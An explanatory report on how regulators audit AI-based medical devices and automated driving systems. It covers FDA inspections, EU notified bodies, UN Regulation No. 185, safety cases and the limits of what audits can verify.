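# Independent audits of AI in healthcare and autonomous vehicles: what they can verify and what they cannot

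## What an audit is and who audits medical and driving AI

An audit is a systematic check in which someone independent of the work compares evidence with criteria set beforehand. Accountants audit a company's books this way, and safety regulators have audited the makers of medical devices and aircraft for decades. Some medical devices and cars now run on artificial intelligence (AI), including driverless taxis in several American cities and hospital software that reads scans. Domain regulators, the public authorities responsible for safety in one industry, are mainly responsible for checking these products. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers medical devices and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers road vehicles. In Europe, private organisations designated by public authorities do much of the work. Most of the methods are older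 than the AI, and experts in them disagree about how much they can establish when a product's behaviour comes from training on data.

This section uses two products as examples of how audits are arranged. One is software that flags suspected bleeds on head CT scans so that a radiologist looks at those patients sooner. The other is a robotaxi, a car with an automated driving system (ADS), which is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set conditions.

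### Audits, tests, inspections, certificates and investigations

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC distinguish between these words, which people mix up in ordinary speech. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing according to a procedure. A laboratory that runs the scan software on 1,000 scans with known diagnoses and counts the bleeds the software misses is testing. Inspection means examining a thing and deciding whether it conforms to requirements, which may be detailed or leave room for professional judgement. A technician who checks a robotaxi's sensors before it leaves the depot is inspecting it.

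In an audit, the auditor gathers information about an object and evaluates how far it meets the requirements. The object can be a product, a process, a service or a company's management system, meaning its written and practised procedures for safety or quality. An auditor might never run the scan software, but might instead read the laboratory's report, ask who chose the 1,000 scans, and check that the version in the report is the one on sale.

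Certification is a third party's statement, made after checking, that a product or company meets the requirements. When a maker issues the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is a statement that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial. None of these statements alone provides a legal guarantee.

An accident investigation starts from a past harm and works back to its causes, including causes nobody had thought to put on a checklist. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board chooses which crashes to investigate and sends recommendations to NHTSA, which runs its own investigations, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

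Definitions of an audit differ in how independent the auditor must be. The European Union Agency for Railways' definition requires only that auditors are not responsible for what they audit, so a company's internal audit department can qualify. ISO/IEC distinguish three parties. The first party is the maker and anyone under its control, including a consultant it hires to run an internal audit. The second party is customers and others with a user's interest, and the third party is people who are neither under the maker's control nor have a user's interest. ISO/IEC group regulators with customers because they protect users, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. This difference matters little, since a regulator does not answer to the maker under either classification.

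ISO allows audit criteria to come from the law, a published standard, or the company's own policies. An auditor can therefore truthfully report that a company follows its own procedure even when the procedure is poor, so anyone reading an audit result needs to know who wrote the criteria.

### Who may check what, and with what power

| Product and place | Who checks | When | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
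| Scan software, United States | FDA | Before sale, on the maker's file; after sale, through inspections and reports of harm | Can refuse permission to sell, enter and inspect premises, and take the maker to court |
| Scan software, European Union | A notified body: a private organisation that an EU state designates to assess devices and audit their makers | Before sale, then at intervals | Can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate that the maker needs in order to sell; national authorities enforce the law |
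| Robotaxi, United States | NHTSA, and some states | NHTSA mostly after the car is on the road; states when they issue permits | NHTSA can demand information, investigate and require a recall; a state can withhold or withdraw a permit |
| Robotaxi, European Union and other type-approval countries | An approval authority, with a technical service: a test organisation that the authority designates to carry out or witness checks | Before sale, then through checks on production and performance | Can refuse or withdraw approval |

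In the US, FDA usually assesses products like the scan software by comparing them with existing devices. It sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI-enabled devices (products that use AI for a medical purpose and fall under device law) are in the middle class. Their makers generally file a notification, called a 510(k), to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. A reviewer who finds the scan software equivalent to an older product has not established whether patients do better with it.

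Even after clearance, every device maker must register with FDA, report adverse events and run a quality management system, and FDA inspectors can visit to check that it does. In Europe, most diagnostic software falls into classes that require a certificate from a notified body, which examines both the company's quality system and the product's technical file.

NHTSA has wide powers over the robotaxi once it is in service. It can require information from the maker, obtain equipment to check compliance, and open investigations, which generally last 4 to 18 months. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was operating within 30 seconds of the impact. But it has a small staff for all its work on vehicle safety, highway safety and fuel economy. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) notes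 that the agency reportedly had 554 active employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

In the United States, the scan software generally needs FDA's permission before it can be sold, but the car does not need NHTSA's. According to NHTSA, the federal government, unlike many others, does not require "type approval", which is official permission for a vehicle design before sale. The United States and Canada instead use self-certification, in which the maker declares that the vehicle meets the safety standards, starts selling it, and may face a check afterwards. Makers do not have to follow the official test procedures. NHTSA (2020) stated that these procedures apply to its own compliance tests, and that a maker may certify a vehicle that the procedures could not test.

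The standards also do not cover most of a robotaxi. They cover parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, and their drafters assumed a human driver. As of July 2026, no federal standard specified how well an ADS must drive. Most robotaxi companies have kept the steering wheel and pedals, so their cars meet the standards and can lawfully go on the road before any federal official has examined their driving. A maker that wants to leave out required equipment must request an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year and is the closest thing American law has to federal permission for a robotaxi. The robotaxi company Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

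Approval before sale puts the burden of proof on the maker before anyone is at risk, but it delays products that may be safer than what they replace, and it needs an authority competent to judge them. Self-certification is faster, but it leaves the regulator to find the faults and works only where the standard is objective enough for a maker to apply to its own product. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said the driving tests that the agency now plans are meant to let a manufacturer "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements" (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The UN rules for driving systems adopted in June 2026 instead require driving at least as good as a competent human's (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). A maker can hardly certify that about itself with certainty,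 so somebody has to judge the evidence.

### AI that these regulators do not reach

The FDA can regulate software only if it is legally a medical device, and much of the AI in a hospital is not. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded from that definition software used to run hospital administration, encourage a healthy lifestyle, keep patient records, or store or display certain data. It also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided that a doctor can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on it.

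The resulting boundary divides radiology software. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, software that analyses the CT image is a device. Software that drafts a summary with a diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings, for the radiologist to revise, can avoid the device rules because FDA does not intend to enforce them against it. FDA still treats software as a device if the decision is urgent. For example, a program that uses a radiologist's score from the head CT of a suspected stroke patient to identify whether to start a particular drug is a device, because the doctor has little time to question the answer. FDA is more lenient with software that estimates the risk of a future heart problem from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

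These distinctions depend on what the software is intended to do, so the maker's description of its purpose strongly influences whether FDA will examine it at all. A hospital can still audit the vendor of an unregulated product if the contract allows it, but it does so as a customer, without a regulator's powers.

Autonomous vehicles have a different regulatory gap. NHTSA can act on defects in any vehicle technology that poses an unreasonable safety risk, including AI, so it can address almost any robotaxi problem after something goes wrong, but it has no driving standard to apply beforehand. States license drivers, write traffic law and set insurance rules. By February 2026, 43 of them had passed laws on automated vehicles, with differing rules on permits and on whether a backup driver must be present. The same robotaxi may therefore face a permit process in one state and very few requirements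 in another.

### Three questions an auditor can ask

In any legal setting, an auditor assessing a safety claim can ask whether the required document or procedure exists, whether people follow it, and whether what it claims about the product is true in the real world. Each question requires much more evidence than the one before it.

Suppose the maker of the scan software has a rule that staff must test every new version on a fixed set of scans before release, and claims that the software detects 90% of bleeds. To confirm that the rule exists, an auditor reads one document and checks its date and signature. To find out whether staff follow it, the auditor needs a list of all releases, picks some that the company did not choose, and looks for test records dated before each release. Interviews also help, because records can be filled in later. To check the 90% claim, the auditor needs scans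 from hospitals that played no part in building the software, with diagnoses made without its help. If 1 scan in 50 shows a bleed, it takes about 5,000 scans to collect 100 bleeds. If the software detected 90 of those 100, its true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

The robotaxi, for example, must stop for a school bus that is letting children off. An auditor can quickly establish that the company has written this requirement down and has a test for it. To find out whether engineers ran that test before every software release, and what they did about failures, the auditor needs release logs, test results and some hours with the people involved. Checking whether the cars actually stop requires evidence from a large number of real encounters with buses in different light, traffic and road layouts, including the encounters that went badly. Claims Journal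 reported in July 2026 that cars run by Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed.

A company may follow a sound procedure and still ship software that fails on an unusual scan, and a small firm with untidy records may have an excellent product. Public documents often answer only the question about procedure. Since 2017, 33 companies have given NHTSA voluntary assessments of their own safety work, and 24 of these were public in March 2026. The assessments describe a company's safety measures but don't show that its engineers carry them out.

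ISO/IEC use the word "verification" only for confirming claims about things that have already happened. For claims about intended future use, they use "validation", which they define as confirming that the claim is plausible. An auditor can verify how many crashes a robotaxi fleet had last year, but can at most find it plausible that the fleet will be as safe next year in a city where it has never driven.

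### Four views of what to audit

Some people favor auditing the company that makes the AI. They think disciplined companies make safer products, and that an outsider can examine a company's discipline more easily than the inside of a trained model. Others favor testing the product before release, on patients and roads the company did not choose. A third group relies on crash counts and injury reports once the product is in use, because they think no earlier test reproduces the variety of real hospitals and streets. Still others distrust audits altogether. They think auditors too often check only the paperwork, depend on the companies they audit, and leave the public more reassured than it should be.

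The factual part of this disagreement is about whether a well-run company makes a safe product, how many scans or miles it would take to show that a serious harm is rare, and how long an audit's findings hold after the software changes or moves to a new hospital or city. The remaining disputes are about whether auditors can see the evidence they need and have reason to trust it, and who should choose, pay and train them.

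## The case for auditing makers of driving systems

People who want regulators to audit the makers of driving systems argue that open roads are too varied for any finite set of tests to cover. Testers can stage a few hundred situations on a track, but a robotaxi will eventually encounter one that nobody staged, such as a mattress sliding off a van or a funeral procession driving through a red light. Supporters of these audits therefore think regulators learn more by examining how the company looks for hazards and what it does when it finds one.

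Governments negotiate common vehicle rules in a forum hosted by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and the forum's 2026 rules for driving systems follow this reasoning. In March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts rely more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The session report appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record on a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

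The EU had reasoned in much the same way four years earlier. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires documents from the maker on top of performance requirements and tests, and its preamble gives the complexity of driving systems as the reason. The Commission also suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, though makers may use another measure if they can justify it. Driving alone would not settle before sale whether a system meets the suggested limit, because a thousand robotaxis driving day and night would need almost 14 months to cover ten million hours once.

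These authorities put more weight on the company's own reasoning than people who would rather test the product do, but none of them proposes to give up testing.

### What a European authority examines

The EU regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, along a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. A robotaxi confined to part of a city can qualify under the first category. So far makers have sold such vehicles under a small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations of each type per year across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting that limit, starting with automated parking. It leaves the assessment procedure in Annex III of the older regulation almost unchanged.

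The maker's file under that procedure has three parts. The first is a short information document that accompanies the application and includes the maker's statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The second is a longer formal package that describes where the car may drive, what each unit of the system does, which software version it runs, and how the car behaves when something breaks. The authority must keep this package available for at least ten years after production ends. The third part, the hazard analysis and its supporting data, is confidential and stays with the maker. Officials can inspect it, for instance at the company's engineering offices, and the maker must preserve it for the same period.

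This protects trade secrets, and it probably lets officials see material that no company would willingly send them. But the authority's own archive lacks the analysis on which the approval depends. An official who doubts that analysis three years later has to go back to the company to read it. Assessors must at least list the versions of the documents they inspected, so others can trace what they saw.

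Engineers do a hazard analysis in two directions. They start from a bad outcome, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist while turning right, and work down to the failures that might cause it. They also start from a part, such as a front camera, and ask what would happen if it stopped working. The analysis has to cover more than broken parts, because a car can misread a foggy junction even when every component works as designed, passengers can misuse the car, and a remote assistant may fail to answer.

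The authority cannot redo all of this, so Annex III provides for "spot checks" that the maker's argument is "understandable and logical" and that the system's functions put it into practice. Assessors also judge whether the maker's test plan was robust enough and whether the maker completed it. An assessor might pick the turning cyclist and trace it from the list of hazards to the design measure, the test of that measure and the result. A missing link is a real fault in the maker's work. If every link holds, the assessor knows that the maker handled this hazard properly and, provided the maker did not choose the example, has some reason to trust its handling of the others. A hazard that never reached the list will stay hidden unless the assessor happens to think of it.

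The maker must show that the robotaxi will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles in similar service, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A robotaxi that prevented hundreds of rear-end collisions but hit more cyclists than human drivers do would fail even if it met the overall target.

### Tests, faults and simulation

The European Commission also sets a minimum programme of physical tests, which the authority must conduct or witness. The maker declares the limits within which its system works, and the authority chooses which combinations of speed, target and road curvature to test. On the track, the car must handle stationary obstacles, crossing pedestrians and vehicles that cut in. The road tests include junctions, roundabouts and temporary roadworks marked with signs and cones.

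Some of the pass marks are precise enough to calculate. Suppose another car cuts in ahead of the robotaxi. The time to collision is the time left before impact if neither car changed speed. The robotaxi must avoid the crash whenever that time is longer than

v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the speed at which the robotaxi is closing on the other car, and β is its braking deceleration, set at 6 metres per second squared when the passengers wear seat belts. The system has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking, and the brakes take τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the sum is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. Under the regulation, a crash may be considered unavoidable if the gap is shorter. The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

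A technical service can stage that cut-in and get a clear answer, but only for one manoeuvre on one surface under one set of lighting conditions. For untested conditions, the maker has to use its documents to demonstrate to the authority's satisfaction that the car remains under control. The maker may even depart from the listed values if it documents its own measures and assumptions and supports them with data from cars in service. The physical tests are therefore partly a check on whether the documents are credible.

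Testers also simulate internal failures by feeding false signals to an electronic unit or interfering with a mechanical part, then compare the car's reaction with the maker's hazard analysis. They check what happens when the connection drops or the remote assistant is absent. These tests are informative because the maker has predicted the car's reaction in writing, and a test can show that the prediction is wrong. However, the procedure covers a fault in only one unit at a time, so it provides much less evidence about two faults that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

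Simulation can cover situations that are hard to stage. The maker must show how closely the simulator's results match physical tests, state the range over which they match, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. It writes this up in a "simulation handbook". The authority may run its own physical tests to check the simulation tools. Simulated driving cannot replace the required physical tests, and the authority may not base an approval on simulation alone.

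These limits are sensible, but engineers can still compare a simulator with reality only where somebody has collected real data. A model of a cyclist that works well on a dry track may be inaccurate for a cyclist in a dark raincoat. Companies most want simulation for rare cases, where they have the least data.

### The certificate for the safety management system

The authority cannot approve the car unless the maker holds a certificate for its safety management system. To get one, the maker submits a description of the system and a signed declaration that the system meets the requirements. The authority or its technical service then audits the maker to check whether the processes are in place, up to date and in use. The audit covers how the maker sets requirements, tracks failures, decides on releases and shares safety information between departments. The maker must also show that it runs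 independent internal audits of its processes, for example every two years.

An auditor can pick 20 failures from the company's tracking system and see whether engineers fixed each one before the next release. This check does not cover failures that nobody logged, and the certificate does not include measurements of how the company's cars drive.

The European Commission's March 2026 amendment broadened this audit. Makers already had to arrange for their suppliers to meet most of the same requirements. The amendment extended this duty to cover any organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the driving system, including service providers and the maker's own sub-organisations. This matters for robotaxis because a separate firm may employ the remote assistants or maintain the sensors.

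A certificate lasts at most three years, and the maker must pass another audit to renew it. The authority can check compliance at any time, and the maker must report relevant changes. The authority must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the maker does not address immediately. The maker can also lose its vehicle approval if the certificate expires or is withdrawn, which gives the audit more force than a voluntary review would have.

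The European Commission requires these auditors to be competent in two vehicle safety standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's systems, and ISO/PAS 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. The auditors must also understand how safety relates to cybersecurity. The Commission's requirements do not include a qualification in machine learning.

After approval, the maker remains responsible for safety for as long as the system is in service. It must notify authorities of serious crashes without delay and report certain other events, such as driving outside the approved conditions, within a month. It must also show in a yearly report that the cars perform consistently with the assessment made before sale. These reports give the authority a way to check later whether it judged the file correctly.

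### How a safety case works

The UN rules put the safety case at the centre. Lawyers at the firm Covington describe its structure in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. An invented safety case for one small part of a robotaxi's work might look like this:

- **Main claim:** The robotaxi drives through roadworks in its service area at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver.
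- **Argument:** A car can go wrong at roadworks by missing the closure, by responding badly to it, or by getting stuck. Each supporting claim deals with one of these.
  - **Claim:** The car recognises a closed lane in time to stop. **Evidence:** It recognised 1,990 of 2,000 closures in recorded drives.
  - **Claim:** It then follows the marked route. **Evidence:** It passed 150 track runs with different layouts of cones and signs.
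  - **Claim:** If it cannot work out the route, it stops safely and gets help. **Evidence:** Tests with a blocked route, and six months of response times from remote assistance.

The main claim could be false even if all of these numbers are accurate. An assessor should ask where the 2,000 recordings came from. If engineers found them through the city's register of permitted roadworks, the set leaves out emergency repairs, such as one that a water company marks with a single cone and a parked van. The assessor should also check whether the ten misses are unrelated or all involve the same layout. The main claim is a comparison with human drivers, but none of the evidence describes how they behave at roadworks.

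A set of successful test reports would hide these gaps, which is the best reason to make a company write down its argument. A written argument also gives assessors from different disciplines specific claims to challenge. But the company writes the argument, and people who set out to show that a product is safe can overlook evidence that it isn't, as happened with the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft before a fatal fire in 2006. The American standard UL 4600, which sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover, therefore calls for an independent assessment of the safety case.

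### What the UN rules add

On 24 June 2026 the UNECE forum voted for two parallel texts on autonomous vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that require type approval, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and is binding on those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, each of which decides whether and how to write it into national law. Both texts require the maker to have an audited safety management system and to submit a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*).

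Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one fifth of the parties to the agreement object, according to the United Nations (2026) notice. The six-month period for objections began on 30 July 2026, when the UN Secretary-General notified governments of the text.

The new rules reach further than the EU's. They cover driving systems in privately owned cars, including those that let the driver look away from the road but expect a person to take over on request. They also compare the system with a competent and careful human driver, which is a stricter standard than the EU's manually driven vehicle because ordinary drivers include drunk and distracted ones. Makers must be able to disable a driving system remotely and keep it off until someone authorised restores it. Sandhu and colleagues explain that the framework also assumes the software does not learn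 while driving in ways that change its behaviour. If it did, a car could drive differently a month after an authority assessed it, with no software release for anyone to examine.

According to UN News, UNECE says that common rules will prevent fragmented national approaches and give consumers confidence. For makers the main attraction is mutual recognition, since a car approved in one country under No. 185 can go on sale in the others without another approval. One thorough audit can then replace a dozen, but a careless one can affect every country that accepts the approval. At the drafting group's parent committee in January, Switzerland asked whether the text's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The UK's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to the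 session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces.

Much therefore depends on whether authorities in different countries interpret the regulatory text the same way. A guidance document dated 13 November 2026 is meant to help with this. According to a summary from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it explains how makers can provide evidence for each requirement, and covers the structure of a safety case and the processes in a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes an earlier version as a table that set the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. That draft added no new obligations, so an authority that interpreted a requirement loosely would not have broken any rule in it.

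Workshops on putting the rules into practice began on 15 October, with Canada, France and Japan as chairs. The secretaries come from the TÜV Association, which represents testing and certification companies, and from OICA, the international association of vehicle makers. These organisations know the subject well, and their members will also carry out the audits or undergo them.

### Safety cases without type approval

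The United States has no approval step in which an authority would have to read a safety case. NHTSA's head of delegation helped negotiate the global text, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, or report why it cannot. Since the vote, NHTSA has begun updating its voluntary guidance. The possible chapters include safety management systems and safety cases, and the agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

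Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, supports both ideas but doubts that they work under self-certification. In its comments to NHTSA, it warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", where the maker alone decides whether a car is safe enough for public roads. It asked for an independent check, by NHTSA or by outside experts. It also argued that comparison with a hypothetical human driver is not enough without objective criteria.

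The objection about criteria applies in Europe too, although less strongly, since an approval authority can refuse a safety case it finds unconvincing. But two competent authorities could read the same case and disagree, and neither could cite a number to show it was right. Supporters of rules that rely on judgement accept this because they think any fixed set of numbers would miss most of what can go wrong.

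Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with a different weakness, which is that auditors depend heavily on what the company discloses. Under the Act, the government authorises self-driving vehicles and holds a named company responsible for how each one drives. The standard is again a careful and competent human driver, and the government consulted in 2026 on the safety principles that will define it in more detail. A company that gives the authorities false safety information, or withholds it, can commit a criminal offence, and a more serious one if someone then dies or is seriously injured. These penalties make it riskier to hide a known hazard from an assessor who sees only a sample of the files, but they can do little about hazards the company has not noticed.

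### Disputes among the supporters

Governments that favour this approach were still finding gaps in No. 185 in autumn 2026. The UK reported that some requirements have no matching assessment instructions, and that some assessment instructions match no requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A maker could therefore face a requirement that no assessor has instructions to check. The UK asked whether to align the two lists, simplify the assessment section or remove it.

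Another British paper, written with the country's Vehicle Certification Agency, considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle that carries it. A supplier could then go through one audit and sell the system to several carmakers, and authorities would not have to repeat the work for every model. The paper warns that requirements are hard to divide between the supplier and the carmaker, that one may withhold information from the other, and that legal responsibility may be unclear. A system tuned for a low car with particular brakes may also behave differently in a van, so the paper proposes still validating it in vehicles.

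The deeper problem is that some newer systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera images to driving decisions. The EU's procedure requires a description of each unit's function and of how each input affects the car's behaviour, which engineers could write for a system with separate modules for seeing, predicting and planning. Japan told the UN working group in October that single-model, or "end-to-end", systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but that their decisions are hard to interpret and reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. A hazard analysis that works down from an accident to the part responsible can get no further than the model as a whole. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amending the rules.

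The same month, the Netherlands suggested a quicker answer, an "AI management system" in which authorities would audit how a company handles its data, develops and checks its models, controls changes and monitors the results. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need for product-specific AI tests and for a new approval whenever a model changes. The proposal is attractive if nobody can say what a useful inspection of the model would involve. It would also require more trust in the company than the EU's procedure does, since an authority would examine how the maker decides that a new model is fit for the road but leave the decision to the maker.

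## The case for auditing makers of medical devices

People who favour auditing device makers think most harmful faults begin as lapses in ordinary company work. Engineers design for the wrong users, a supplier changes a component without telling anyone, or support staff close the first complaints as user error. Each lapse leaves traces in the company's records, which an inspector can find without knowing how to read a brain scan. For an AI product, the inspector can also review how the company chose its data.

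The historical evidence supports a weaker version of this. According to FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the manual its inspectors follow, Congress let the agency regulate device design in 1990 after findings that faulty design lay behind "a significant proportion" of recalls. A significant proportion of recalls need not mean most failures, and the findings are more than 35 years old. But the point about design is probably stronger for software than it was for pacemakers, because every copy of a program is identical. Little can go wrong in manufacturing, and the remaining faults come from design, data, suppliers or updates. FDA once took the idea further with a pilot called Pre-Cert, which explored lighter product review for software companies with good practices.

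American and European auditors now work largely from the same international standard, ISO 13485, which covers quality management systems in the device industry. FDA wrote it into US law through the Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026. Under the standard, a maker must plan its design work, test whether the result meets the specification and suits its intended use, control its suppliers, investigate complaints and correct the causes of problems. It must also manage risk throughout by listing what could hurt a patient, reducing each hazard and checking that the reduction worked.

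### How FDA inspects a device maker

FDA ranks firms by risk to decide which to inspect. It first inspects makers of high-risk devices awaiting approval, then firms with earlier violations or a specific warning sign. Next are firms that make high-risk devices and have never been inspected, followed by makers of implants, of products with many recalls or injury reports, and of products new to the market. The scan software that flags suspected bleeds is a medium-risk product in the US. Its maker is most likely to be inspected soon after clearance or after something has gone wrong, and might otherwise wait a long time.

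Before arriving, investigators read the injury reports, recalls and complaints that FDA holds. On site, they tour the premises, interview staff, watch people work, and use the maker's risk files to decide where to look. FDA divides the quality system into six areas: design, changes, suppliers, production, management oversight, and a broad area for measurement and improvement that includes complaints.

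Their depth depends on the firm's inspection history. At a firm with no record of inspections, the investigator must cover at least 22 listed topics in these areas, including software validation, complaint handling and internal audits. At a firm with an acceptable record, the minimum is one topic per area, so an investigator could examine how engineers reviewed the design of the scan software without opening its test records.

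Under FDA's retired inspection method, investigators confirmed that a procedure existed and then sampled records to see whether staff followed it, as NSF's *FDA Medical Device Inspections* describes. At an industry town hall in April, FDA (2026) confirmed that investigators no longer use a statistical sampling plan. They use their judgement to choose records, based on the product's risks and their own experience. This makes them more likely to find the worst cases, but it means a clean result has no margin of error. If an inspector drew 20 complaint files at random from a large archive and found no mistakes, the true share of mishandled complaints could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Nobody can calculate such a figure for files chosen by judgement.

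At the end of the inspection, the investigator lists significant violations on Form 483, with the most serious first and a warning that the list is not exhaustive. Under FDA rules, investigators must not use the form to criticise the adequacy, safety or efficacy of a design. They may write that the maker of the scan software skipped a test that its own procedure required, but not that the software misses too many bleeds. For high-risk devices, FDA tells them to collect the documents and take doubts about the design to its product reviewers, who also judge the clinical evidence before a product goes on sale. An inspection therefore checks mainly whether procedures exist and whether people follow them.

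The firm should reply within 15 business days with its corrections. FDA classifies each inspection as calling for no action, voluntary action or official action. Official action often means a warning letter, FDA's principal way of notifying a firm of violations. FDA then inspects the firm again to see whether it fixed them. If a firm keeps committing violations, FDA can ask for a yearly audit by an outside consultant, for up to two years, and a statement from the chief executive that the firm has made the corrections. After that, FDA can seek a seizure, an injunction or a prosecution.

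By 6 May 2026 FDA had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new rule. Keisha Thomas, an FDA compliance official, told a conference that risk management was the top observation, followed by outsourcing and complaint handling (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*). These are close to the weak points that supporters of audits would predict, but the ranking may partly reflect where inspectors looked, because FDA had just told them to concentrate on risk. The ranking also covers all devices and does not separate out AI products.

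FDA's May 2023 warning letter to iRhythm, a maker of heart monitors, shows some of what an inspection can find in a device that depends on an algorithm. The company's Zio AT patch detects irregular rhythms and transmits them for review, but it stopped transmitting once it reached a preset limit. FDA faulted the company's quality system and incident reporting, and objected that it promoted the monitor for high-risk patients, a use FDA had not cleared. Inspectors could reach these findings without measuring the algorithm's accuracy.

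### Internal audits and management reviews

A device maker must also audit itself, and its senior managers must review how the quality system is working. For decades FDA chose not to read the audit reports, a policy set out in its *CPG Sec. 130.300*. The usual argument for such a policy is that people write more honestly when no regulator will see what they write.

That protection no longer exists. FDA stated in April that investigators may read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, including those written before February 2026. FDA expects them to look at these processes when they inspect a firm for the first time or before a high-risk device is approved. In other inspections, they may open the records if other findings lead them there, for example when a design fault has caused a significant recall. In May, Thomas described this access a little more narrowly, telling the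 conference that investigators need a reason to look, such as violations in risk management.

This could be the most useful change in the new rule. Suppose an internal auditor at the scan software company warned in 2024 that test scans had leaked into the training data, and nobody followed it up. An investigator would learn more from reading that report than from a week of interviews. But auditors may write less candidly if they know investigators can read their reports. A Johnson & Johnson lawyer at the same conference said that the company had trained its staff on the change and was being "more careful" about the language of internal audits, Eglovitch reports. It is too early to know whether this means only adding context so that outsiders don't misread findings, or also leaving out warnings.

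### What a notified body does

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a notified body does both the company audit and the product review, which FDA divides between its inspectors and reviewers. The notified body assesses a technical file containing the device's intended purpose, design, risk analysis, test results and clinical evaluation. A European auditor who doubts that the scan software detects enough bleeds can therefore raise the doubt formally, and the notified body can refuse the certificate.

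The number of files the notified body reads depends on the risk class. For the highest class, it assesses the file of every product. For the middle classes, it generally assesses a sample that includes at least one product from each group or category the maker sells. Software belongs in the highest class if doctors use its output for decisions that could cause death, so the scan software may well need its own full review. If a company sells a dozen lower-risk imaging products, the notified body might examine only one or two files before issuing the certificate, and others later.

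Certificates last up to five years. During that time the notified body must audit the maker at least once every 12 months. At least once every five years it must visit unannounced, because a company can prepare for a scheduled audit, as the French implant maker PIP did when it hid its use of industrial silicone. On unannounced visits the auditors also test samples of the product or check them against the technical file. The notified body may also visit important suppliers.

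A software company has no production line for an auditor to inspect unannounced. The nearest equivalent is probably for the auditor to ask an engineer, without notice, to show which version of the scan software hospitals are currently receiving, and to compare it with the version in the technical file. The auditor could also ask to see the live list of known bugs before the company has time to edit it.

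The yearly visits let European auditors check whether a company dealt with last year's findings, while a medium-risk American maker may go much longer between inspections. But FDA told makers that a notified body's audit against ISO 13485 cannot replace the internal audits the US regulation requires, partly because that regulation adds requirements to the standard. Makers can still use the notified body's findings to decide where to look more closely.

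### One audit for several countries

A company that sells in several countries could face a separate inspection from each regulator. Under the voluntary Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), a recognised private organisation can check the company against the requirements of all participating regulators in one audit. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States take part. The FDA began work on the programme with other regulators in 2012, joined a pilot from 2014 to 2016, and has used the full programme since 2017.

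The FDA accepts these audits in place of its own routine inspections. Its staff review and classify each report, and they can still inspect a participating firm before approving a high-risk product, after a regulatory action or in response to a specific concern. An auditing organisation that finds a public health threat, fraud or a counterfeit product must tell the regulators within five working days of the end of the audit.

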